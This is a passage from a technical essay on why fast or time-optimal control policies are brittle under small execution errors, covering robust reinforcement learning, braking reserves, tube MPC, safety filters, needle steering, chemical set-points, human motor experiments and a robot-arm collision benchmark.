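| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
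| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

Part of the reward is for moving forward quickly, so a low return without disturbances partly reflects a slow robot. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the older methods show the expected trade-off, beating TD3 under the strongest attack but earning a third less without disturbances. They also earn a third less under purely random errors, 2,571 against 3,925. On Ant and HalfCheetah, their returns are so low that training seems to have failed. Nie and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and Tessler and colleagues had reported gains in most tasks, so the results may reflect tuning as much as the methods.

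Even the best policy in the table loses about half its return or more under the strongest attack, and nearly three quarters on each of three robots. Training with random errors, without an adversary, gave a large part of the protection on Ant but none on HalfCheetah.

Policies robust to one disturbance were not always robust to another. In separate experiments with PPO, another standard algorithm, Nie and colleagues trained a Walker2d policy with random errors. Its reward was slightly higher than ordinary PPO's when tested with random errors (4,393 against 4,283) but lower under the strongest attack (899 against 1,319), though results varied enough between seeds that the second gap could be due to chance. Changing the weighting of the two critics showed the same trade-off more consistently. More weight on the ordinary critic helped against random errors and more on the worst-case critic helped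 against strong attacks, so tuning can't settle the choice for an engineer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect.

### Testing only the corners

Training an adversary also takes computing time. Kim and Shibuya (2026), in *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, reduce this time by assuming that the worst disturbance is always an extreme one. If a robot has three motors and each command ranges from −1 to 1, the possible commands form a cube with eight corners. The critic rates the mixture for all eight corners at once, and the method uses the lowest rating.

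They justify this by approximating the critic as linear or convex in the action. The argument holds for a linear critic, but a convex critic is bowl-shaped and can have its lowest point inside the cube. The shortcut is safe if the critic is dome-shaped, as expected near the policy's best action. The assumption is natural on Racetrack, because the most harmful replacement for braking is full acceleration.

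On Hopper, with α = 0.1, 1,000 training steps took 3.69 seconds, 44% less than the 6.54 seconds for Tessler's method with equal numbers of actor and adversary steps. The two methods' policies were about equally robust to changes in body mass. Tessler's method was just as fast, at 3.67 seconds, with ten actor steps per adversary step, though Kim and Shibuya say that updating the adversary less often usually makes the policy less robust. They tested only Hopper, and they varied its mass instead of disturbing its actions. The number of corners doubles with each added motor, so a humanoid robot with 17 motors would have 131,072.

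### More practice in weak regions

Gros and colleagues train a Racetrack policy more in the parts of the map where it performs badly, whereas an adversary makes errors worse everywhere. They pause training at regular intervals for an evaluation stage, which uses deep statistical model checking to estimate the policy's performance from different parts of the map. They then start more training runs in the weak regions, or replay experience from them more often.

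The shift can be large. The earlier policy succeeds 95% of the time from nine tenths of the cells and 20% of the time from the rest. Making starts proportional to the failure rate, instead of spreading them evenly, raises the share of training runs that begin in the weak tenth from 10% to 64%. Rough estimates of the failure rates can be enough for this purpose. By the Okamoto bound, an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence needs 185 runs per region, a hundredth of the number for an error of 0.01.

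A high failure rate can also mean that a region is hopeless. A car that starts fast and close to a wall may be unable to avoid a crash, and more practice there teaches it nothing. Gros, Müller and colleagues therefore use regret, the gap between the policy's performance and the best achievable performance, which they estimate because the exact optimum is usually unknown. In a hopeless state, the true regret is zero. They also restart runs from states the policy reached earlier, so training can begin at speed in the middle of a difficult bend as well as from rest.

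Evaluation stages don't prepare a driver for errors worse than those in the simulator, so they avoid the pessimism of training against an adversary. But they therefore find only the weaknesses that show up at the simulated level of noise. A driver that practises with a 10% failure rate gets no extra practice at bends that become dangerous only at 20%.

### The price of a braking reserve

For a planned course, we can calculate exactly how much time robustness adds. In the earlier example of a car that must stop at a wall d metres ahead, the fastest trip takes 2√d seconds. Suppose the driver still accelerates at the full 1 metre per second squared but plans to brake at only b < 1.

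If the top speed is v, the car covers v²/2 metres while accelerating and v²/(2b) while braking. These must add up to d, so v² = 2db/(1 + b). The two phases last v and v/b seconds, and the whole trip takes

T = √(2d(1 + b)/b).

Now suppose the driver keeps accelerating for δ seconds too long and then brakes with full force. The car stops in time as long as v + δ is at most √d, the top speed of the fastest trip. For d = 100 m, this gives:

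| Planned braking b | Trip time | Extra time | Longest delay before full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 s | none | none |
| 0.95 | 20.26 s | 1.3% | 0.13 s |
| 0.9 | 20.55 s | 2.7% | 0.27 s |
| 0.8 | 21.21 s | 6.1% | 0.57 s |
| 0.5 | 24.49 s | 22.5% | 1.84 s |

Each second of permitted delay adds a little over two seconds to the travel time. The same reserve also covers weak brakes, so a driver who plans with b = 0.8 still stops in time if the brakes deliver 20% less force than they should. But any reserve used for weak brakes is no longer available for delay. If the brakes are 20% weak, stopping in time takes the whole reserve, and even a short delay makes the car hit the wall.

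Protecting against the delay alone adds much less time. The driver can accelerate to 9.43 m/s, the same top speed as in the plan with b = 0.8, then coast for 1.18 seconds and brake fully. If the throttle sticks for up to 0.57 seconds, the driver shortens the coasting and still stops in time. This trip takes 20.03 seconds, only 0.2% longer than the fastest one. The coasting gives no protection once braking has begun, because the car needs its full braking force for the last 44 metres.

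The time a reserve adds therefore depends heavily on which error it guards against. Here, guarding against a late switch adds almost no time, while guarding against weak brakes through the whole stop adds 6%. For the drone team, planning with reduced thrust everywhere added 24%, in a harder task and on a real machine.

### A robot arm that slows down only where it must

Industrial robots often have to follow a fixed path, for example when welding or cutting, and can vary only their speed along it. One simple remedy for tracking errors is to plan with torque limits below the motors' actual limits, which keeps a uniform reserve of torque. Pham and Pham (2017), in *Time-Optimal Path Tracking via Reachability Analysis*, call this clearly sub-optimal and instead calculate how fast the robot can move at each point and still follow the path.

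At any point, the torque in each joint is

torque = a·u + b·x + c,

where u is the acceleration along the path, x is the square of the speed along it, and a, b and c depend on the robot's position. If the arm is slightly off the path, these three coefficients change. A time-optimal plan keeps at least one motor at its limit almost all the time, so after a small change there may be no acceleration at all that respects every limit. The controller then has to break off its correction, and the error grows.

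To prevent this, Pham and Pham divide the path into 100 stages and work backwards from the end to find the acceptable speeds at each stage. A speed is acceptable if some acceleration leads to an acceptable speed at the next stage and keeps every torque within its limits, for every change in the coefficients up to a chosen size R. This requires a torque reserve of R√(u² + x² + 1), which grows with the robot's speed and the size of its acceleration. The acceptable speeds at each stage form an interval, whose two ends are found by solving two small optimisation problems. During the motion, the controller picks the highest acceleration that keeps the robot within the intervals.

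Pham and Pham tested the controller on a simulated six-joint arm that started 0.1 radians off its path. They compared it with a controller that follows the time-optimal trajectory and with one that adjusts its timing during the motion but doesn't look ahead.

| Controller | Largest position error | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time-optimal trajectory | 0.493 rad | 1.017 s |
| Timing adjusted without looking ahead | 0.491 rad | 1.017 s |
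| Robust speed limits | 0.10 rad | 1.021 s |

With the robust limits, the error never exceeded its starting value. Pham and Pham say these limits add about 1% to the optimal time, but the durations they list differ by only 0.4%. The arm slowed down mostly where it was already decelerating. The controller without lookahead did well at first, but 18% of the way along the path it had no permitted acceleration, and its error rose sharply.

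Preparing the limits took 0.16 seconds on a laptop and each control step took half a millisecond, which is fast enough for a real arm. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one simulated motion with a single error at the start, whereas a real robot faces new disturbances throughout its motion. The researchers do not establish how large an initial error their controller can handle, and they only conjecture that always picking the highest permitted acceleration gives the shortest time.

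### Extra switches

Some machines can't brake at partial strength, such as 80% of full force. A small spacecraft thruster, for instance, may only be on or off. Olivier and colleagues make such controls more robust by adding short pulses, which give the controller more switching times to adjust after a disturbance.

Suppose the car can only accelerate or brake at full force, and its plan includes a stretch of braking with acceleration before and after it. If the car is on course to stop 1 m too far along, the controller can brake earlier for the same length of time. This leaves the final speed unchanged, but during the stretch the car is slower than planned by 2 m/s for each second of shift. Moving the stopping point back by 1 m therefore takes a shift of 0.05 seconds if the stretch lasts 10 seconds, but 0.5 seconds if it lasts only 1 second.

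For the general case, Olivier and colleagues build a matrix showing how much the endpoint moves when each switching time changes. When there are more switching times than conditions at the target, many adjustments would correct a given error, and they choose the smallest. The size of this adjustment is at most the error divided by σ, the smallest nonzero singular value of the matrix. This value measures how strongly the switching times affect the endpoint in the direction where their effect is weakest. They then place the extra pulses to make the controls as robust as possible by a similar measure. The calculation assumes small errors because it treats the endpoint as a linear function of the switching times.

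Keeping a braking reserve by using pulses adds about as much time as braking more gently. To brake at 0.8 on average, a car with on-off controls has to accelerate for 10% of the braking phase. If the pulses are short, the 100 m trip again takes about 6% longer than the fastest one. When the brakes are weaker than expected, the controller shortens the pulses or leaves them out. Pulses before the final stretch of braking add less time but, like coasting, do not help once that stretch has begun.

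### Tightened constraints

Tube model predictive control adapts the MPC used by several of the drones and race cars to handle errors of limited size. It plans a course as if there were no errors, adds a correction that pulls the machine back towards that course, and works out how far the machine can still stray. This distance defines a region around the course, called the tube, that the machine cannot leave.

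Take a cart that can move up to 1 m per step and may slip by up to 5 cm each time. The controller removes half of the existing deviation at every step. A deviation of 10 cm then shrinks to 5 cm before the next slip adds at most another 5 cm, so a cart that starts on course never strays more than 10 cm. The planner needs two changes:

- It treats every wall as if it stood 10 cm closer.
- It plans at most 95 cm of movement per step, because the correction may need the other 5 cm.

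With this method, called constraint tightening, a plan that stays within the tightened limits keeps the real cart within the true ones. Over 95 m, the tighter speed limit lengthens the trip from 95 steps to 100, or by about 5%. A weaker correction that removes a fifth of the deviation would need 25 cm of clearance but the same 5 cm of movement. In this example, the speed that the planner gives up depends only on the size of the slips, while better feedback lets the cart pass closer to the wall.

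The method suits small, frequent errors. Like the robust sets described earlier, it does not help on Racetrack's wet road, where a brake can fail completely. Planners there need a limit on the number of failures or a probability for each one.

### Safety filters

A safety filter, like the one Cao and Borrelli added to their racing expert, leaves the policy unchanged but replaces any action that could lead to an unrecoverable state.

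On Racetrack, a filter that assumes perfect execution lets a car at speed 5 get within 10 free cells of a wall, where a single failed brake causes a crash. To tolerate one failure, the filter must also check what happens if the command fails, and it must step in while the car still has at least 15 free cells in which to stop. Once a failure has used up the 5 spare cells, the filter cannot protect against another until the car has slowed down or turned away.

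If the brakes may be up to 10% weak, the filter can force the car to brake as soon as its distance from the wall falls to v²/1.8 metres, the distance a car at speed v may need to stop. With this filter, a time-optimal driver accelerates until the car reaches this limit, then keeps it at the limit until it stops at the wall. If the brakes are perfect, the car slows at 0.9 on average and the trip takes 20.55 seconds, exactly as long as the plan with b = 0.9. Unlike the plan, the filter works with any driver and doesn't slow the car when it isn't near the limit.

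Another kind of filter limits how quickly a machine may approach danger. Suppose a cart responds directly to speed commands, and the filter caps its speed towards a wall at 2h metres per second, where h is the distance in metres. If the cart executes commands perfectly, it slows down smoothly and never touches the wall. If the wheels add up to 0.1 m/s to every command, the cart can hit the wall at 0.1 m/s. Lowering the cap by 0.1 m/s prevents this. But when the wheels add no error, the cart then stops 5 cm short of the wall, so it cannot reach a goal closer than that, however long it takes.

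All these guarantees depend on the size of disturbance the engineer assumed. If the filter allows for brakes that are 10% weak but they are actually 20% weak, the car from the 100 m trip hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. Filters learned from experience, such as the one Sue and colleagues train by Q-learning, need no model of the machine, but they guarantee nothing about disturbances that never occurred during training.

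## Does the pattern hold outside racing?

Gros and colleagues suspected in 2020 that fast policies are brittle in many applications besides Racetrack. Nothing in the mechanism is specific to cars. A fast or cheap plan should fail under small errors if three conditions hold:

- Danger limits the plan. Without the danger, the planner would go further in the same direction.
- An error near the danger does harm before anyone can undo it.
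- The planner left errors out of its calculation, or assumed that they are smaller than they are.

If one of these is missing, the pattern should weaken or disappear. A robot whose straight route passes 5 m from a wall gains nothing by going closer. A car that overshoots its goal on an open field loses time but can drive back. SARSA's value estimates included the effects of its own random moves, so it learned a route away from the cliff. The errors must also be large enough to matter, since a drone that holds its position to the millimetre can safely pass a centimetre from a gate.

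The pattern also appears in Pham and Pham's simulated robot arm, although the harm there was a growing position error rather than a crash. For other tasks, the evidence ranges from measurements of people to loose analogies.

### Steering a needle through tissue

Doctors use needles to take tissue samples, inject drugs and place radioactive seeds in tumours. A steerable needle is flexible and has a slanted tip, so it curves as the doctor pushes it in. Rotating the base by 180 degrees turns the tip over and makes the needle curve the other way. The needle moves like a car that can steer only fully left or fully right, so its steering is bang-bang.

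*The Stochastic Motion Roadmap* (Alterovitz, Simeon and Goldberg, 2007) compares two ways of planning a needle's path. One finds the shortest path to the target. The other samples many possible states of the needle and simulates each action repeatedly to estimate where the needle may end up. It then solves the resulting Markov decision process for the plan most likely to reach the target without a collision. In the paper's example, the shortest path had a 35% probability of success, and the most reliable path had an 83% probability.

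Alterovitz, Branicky and Goldberg describe a similar comparison in more detail in *Motion Planning Under Uncertainty for Image-guided Medical Needle Steering* (2008). After each short push, a medical image shows where the tip is, and the doctor either pushes on or turns the tip over first. During the push, the tissue may deflect the tip by a random angle. This is an execution error. For every state s, the planner calculates the highest achievable probability of success,

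p(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) p(s′),

where p is 1 at the target and 0 in an obstacle. Unlike the equation for the shortest expected time, this one has no cost per step, so the planner ignores the length of the path. With 800,000 states, the calculation took one to two minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. The doctor could then look up the best action after each image.

In a simulated needle procedure on an ultrasound image of a prostate, the shortest path had a 36.7% chance of success, compared with 73.7% for the most reliable path. In the model, the needle moves at constant speed between images, so the shortest path is also the quickest.

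This task meets all three conditions. In another of the 2008 examples, the shortest path runs through a narrow gap between obstacles, while the most reliable path stays farther from them. The planner doesn't allow backing the needle out for another attempt, because a retracted needle tends to follow the channel it has already cut. The shortest-path planner assumes that the needle never deflects.

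The needle can also reach its steering limit, much as a car can reach its braking limit. In these simulations, each push turns the needle 9 degrees left or right. If the plan already needs a right turn at every push to get round a bone, the needle cannot correct a deflection to the left.

Planning for errors helps only up to a point. For a needle that could turn more tightly, the best plan succeeded 77% of the time when deflections had a standard deviation of 10 degrees, but only 29% of the time at 20 degrees. Alterovitz and colleagues also ran a test in which only turning the tip over became less reliable. As the standard deviation for this action rose from 5 to 20 degrees, the best plans used it less often, and their success rate fell from 99% to 73%. A robust plan may therefore avoid unreliable actions as well as dangerous places.

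All these results come from two-dimensional simulations. The researchers chose the size of the deflections themselves, leaving later work to estimate it from images of real insertions. They also compared two extremes, a plan that ignores risk and one that ignores length. A path only slightly longer than the shortest might have been nearly as safe as the most reliable one, as with the first few spare cells in the braking example. They proposed weighing length against reliability as future work.

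### Set-points in process plants

A chemical plant often has two layers of control. An optimiser calculates the most profitable set-points, which are target values for quantities such as temperature, pressure and liquid level. Faster controllers then try to hold the plant at these values despite changes in the feed. The objective is profit instead of time, but the argument about clearance still applies. If a more concentrated product earns more, the optimiser raises the concentration until it reaches a limit, because nothing in its calculation makes it stop earlier.

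Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz (2023), in *ARRTOC*, put the controllers' errors into the choice of set-point. If f(x) is the profit at set-point x and Δ is the amount by which the plant strays from it, their method chooses the x that maximises

min over Δ of f(x + Δ),

on condition that x + Δ stays within every limit. The minimum covers all errors up to a certain size. The researchers take that size from simulations of the controllers and set it separately for each quantity, because a controller may hold the pressure very steady and let the concentration drift.

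One test outside racing used a simulated evaporator, which boils off a solvent to concentrate a product. Its most profitable set-point lies where three limits meet, including the highest permitted concentration (0.9) and the lowest permitted liquid level (2 m). A controller that strays equally to both sides of a limit breaks it half the time, and here there are three limits. Across seven controller tunings, the plant was outside its limits about 40% to 70% of the time.

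The robust set-points back off from the limits by the largest error seen in each quantity, much like the tightened constraints described earlier. With the worst controllers, the robust set-points are a concentration of 0.77 and a level of 2.23 m. If the plant could hold its set-points exactly, backing off would lower the profit from $89 to $58 per second. But in the simulation with disturbances, the set-point that would ideally earn $89 earned only $23 per second, while the robust one earned almost $50. Across all seven tunings, the robust set-points broke a limit about 10% of the time on average.

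Robustness reduced profit less when the controller was better tuned. The robust set-point gave up 11% of the ideal profit with the best tuning and 35% with the worst.

These gains depend on how Ahmed and colleagues scored a violation. They counted the profit as zero whenever the plant was outside a limit and as normal once it came back. With the worst controllers, the plant spent about 30% of the time within its limits at the most profitable set-point. Since 30% of $89 is about $27, close to the $23 it earned, the scoring rule accounts for most of the loss. In a plant where a brief violation costs little, staying near the limit might be better.

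### A bioreactor that can fail for good

In a continuous bioreactor, microbes live in a tank that receives fresh nutrients while liquid flows out. Productivity is the flow rate multiplied by the concentration of microbes. A faster flow raises productivity up to a point, but if liquid leaves faster than the microbes can multiply, the population collapses. Engineers call this wash-out, and restarting the tank can take days or weeks. In the reactor that Ahmed and colleagues simulate, productivity peaks at a flow of 0.450 tank volumes per hour, and wash-out begins at 0.495, only 10% faster.

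The controller in the simulation adjusts the flow to hold the biomass at a set-point. All ten runs washed out at the most productive set-point, about 9.0 kg per cubic metre, but none did at the robust set-point of 8.5. A common rule of thumb is to back off by the full expected error, which here gives 8.0. This was also safe, but the robust set-point produced 10% more.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the failures to the best set-point being close to wash-out, but their equations don't support this. At steady state, a faster flow leaves less biomass in the tank. Holding biomass at 9.0 takes a flow of 0.455, while holding it at 8.5 takes 0.469, which is closer to wash-out. The lower set-point must therefore be safer for some other reason.

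One possibility is that a set-point of 9.0 is sometimes unattainable. The biomass concentration in the tank can be at most half the nutrient concentration in the feed, so no flow can maintain 9.0 when the feed falls below 18 kg per cubic metre, which is one standard deviation below its average. The simulation still shows that a small change of set-point can make the difference between certain failure and no failure, but it provides little evidence about the danger of running close to the wash-out flow.

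Ahmed and colleagues also give an example in which the best point is not at a limit. Their mathematical function has a tall, narrow peak and a lower, broader one. The narrow peak has a value of 20.9 but averaged only 12.4 in a simulated run with errors of up to 0.3. The broad peak, at 17.9, averaged 16.1. A steep drop on all sides therefore lowers the average just as a wall does. When they reduced the largest error to 0.1, the narrow peak was also the best robust choice, so planning for errors did not change which peak to choose.

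### People who allow for their own errors

Hurried movements are inaccurate, so people face the same problem as a fast machine. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (2013) describes an experiment in which Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy asked people to touch a screen quickly. Touching a green circle earned a reward, and touching a red circle that partly overlapped it carried a penalty. The finger rarely lands exactly where a person aims, so aiming at the middle of the green circle risks touching the red one. The participants came close to choosing the aim point with the highest average score.

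The three researchers apply statistical decision theory to such tasks in a later review, *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* (2008). The theory rates each aim point by its average score over all the places where the finger may land. Suppose a strip 18 mm wide is worth one point, and touching a wide strip along its left edge costs five. A finger that strays over the left edge loses six points in all, while one that strays over the right edge loses only one. The best aim is therefore to the right of the middle. If the finger's landing points scatter with standard deviation σ, in millimetres, the best shift is

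σ² · ln(6) / 18.

Doubling the scatter makes the best shift four times as large:

| Scatter σ | Best shift from the middle | Average score, aiming at the middle | Average score, best aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.4 mm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 mm | 1.6 mm | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 6 mm | 3.6 mm | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Someone with a steady hand can ignore the penalty, but someone with a shaky hand loses a quarter of the achievable score by ignoring it. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (2026) makes the same point about penalty kicks in football, where an experienced player can aim close to the post but a less accurate one does better aiming nearer the middle of the goal.

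In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (2010), people shifted their aim when touching a penalty circle lost them points. The circle appeared above, below, left or right of the target, and people's average landing point moved away from it by a similar amount in each position.

The danger in these tasks limits where people can aim, and they cannot undo a touch. But the pattern does not appear, because people allow for their errors. These experiments show that acting fast does not necessarily make someone vulnerable to small errors.

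They do not show that people know exactly how inaccurate they are. According to *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model*, this kind of experiment is not very sensitive to such knowledge. In the example above, a person with 4 mm of scatter who plans for 3 mm would shift the aim by 0.9 mm instead of 1.6 mm. The average score would fall by less than 1%, which an experimenter could hardly detect.

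### When every moment costs points

In the pointing task, people had to be quick but earned nothing extra for being quicker. In *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) made the value of a target fall steadily to zero over time. Slower hits therefore earned less, but faster movements were more likely to miss.

Suppose a person hits the target 60% of the time with a movement of 0.3 seconds, 80% with 0.4 seconds and 90% with 0.5 seconds. If the target's value falls steadily to zero over one second, the person earns on average 42%, 48% and 45% of its starting value, so the middle speed is best. If the value falls to zero over 0.6 seconds, the averages are 30%, 27% and 15%, and the fastest movement is best. A planner that assumed every movement would hit would always choose the fastest.

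Each person played with two rates of decline. For 13 of the 16 people, performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of someone who chose the best possible movement time. A test with so few people can miss moderate differences, but there was no sign that they just moved as fast as they could. However, a miss only forfeits the reward, so the experiment does not test how people behave when moving fast brings them close to something harmful.

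Another experiment is more like a racing car cutting a corner. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney (2012) had people reach quickly around a virtual obstacle to a target on a screen. Touching the target earned money and touching the obstacle lost it. The researchers compared each person with an ideal planner that had the same random movement errors but chose the plan with the highest average winnings. The predictions agreed well with what people did. The best plan for each person already included some clearance from the obstacle, because the calculation took their errors into account.

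### People who aim too close to the edge

Other experiments found people taking too much risk. Many used an asymmetric payoff, in which a mistake in one direction is penalized more than an equal mistake in the other. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* (2015) gives the example of ski jumping, where a jumper should take off as close to the edge of the ramp as possible but can't time the take-off perfectly. People in its experiment did not choose the best time to act when the payoff was asymmetric.

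Suppose a reaching movement earns one point for each centimetre, up to a line at 30 cm, and nothing if it crosses the line. If the hand's end points scatter with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the best aim is 27.8 cm, which earns 27.4 points on average. Aiming at 29 cm earns only 24.2 points, because the hand crosses the line in one attempt out of six. Aiming at 26.5 cm, a slightly larger mistake in the safe direction, earns 26.5. As with the car that brakes for a wall, coming too close is a much worse mistake than stopping too early.

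*Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* (2021) reports that the average end point lay beyond the best aim point in all seven groups of participants at the end of the first phase, when everyone played alone. People who continued to play alone kept taking too much risk.

Practice does not reliably correct this. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (2016), people still planned badly after 2,250 attempts. Some moved their timing towards the reference time instead of the safer optimum. The paper suggests they may have been following a simple rule about where to aim.

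Lack of information doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* (2019) used a quick out-and-back movement towards a line 30 cm away, and found that showing people how much their own movements varied did not improve their choices. Knowing the size of one's errors is evidently not enough, because a person must also work out how much room to leave for them.

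These measurements support the idea that ignoring or underweighting errors leads to excessive risk near a limit. They also rule out the general claim that people handle motor errors well. The same person might choose a sensible aim beside a penalty circle but go too close to a line. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that the asymmetry alone causes this difference.

### Robot arms among obstacles

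A household robot that reaches past a bottle to pick up an apple can knock the bottle over. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test how often this happens. Their benchmark has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four furnished settings, such as an office and a kitchen. They fine-tuned three vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models learned by passive imitation from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner that avoids collisions.

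In the cluttered scenes, the researchers placed 6 to 15 obstacles in the space the arm had moved through in a demonstration. They counted a collision if the robot shifted an object other than the target by more than 1 cm, turned it by more than 0.1 radians, or kept pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons.

| Model | Success, clear scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Collisions, clear scenes | Collisions, cluttered scenes |
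|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 12% | 32% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 15% | 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 9% | 39% |

For π0.5 and X-VLA, the collision rate roughly tripled between zero and six obstacles, then rose only slightly between six and 15.

The benchmark also includes 13 kinds of perturbation, but none of them changes a movement that the network has chosen. They alter the camera image, the wording of the instruction, or the look and identity of objects. On average they lowered the success rate by only two percentage points. Reworded instructions lowered it the most, by six to eight points, but reaching for the wrong object after misreading an instruction is a policy error.

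RoboPRO is only an analogy for the problem of fast policies. The obstacles restrict the robot's path, and the robot cannot undo a collision that knocks over a bottle. But the score does not reward speed, and Li and colleagues do not compare fast movements with slow ones or measure how closely the demonstrations pass the obstacles. The collisions could just as easily come from poor perception or a bad grasp as from a route with too little clearance.

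In the cluttered scenes, the most successful model, π0.5, also had the fewest collisions, so a more capable policy isn't necessarily more dangerous. However, capability here means finishing the task, whereas in the drone experiments it meant finishing quickly.

For π0.5, the collision rate rose from 19% on single-skill tasks to 32% on longer tasks that combine two to four skills. In both groups, 9% of all runs succeeded despite a collision, so the increase came entirely from failed runs. Li and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate until the robot is in situations unlike its training data, where it can neither finish the task nor avoid the obstacles. Ross and Bagnell explained the failures of passive imitators the same way, and this can happen even when the expert is in no hurry.
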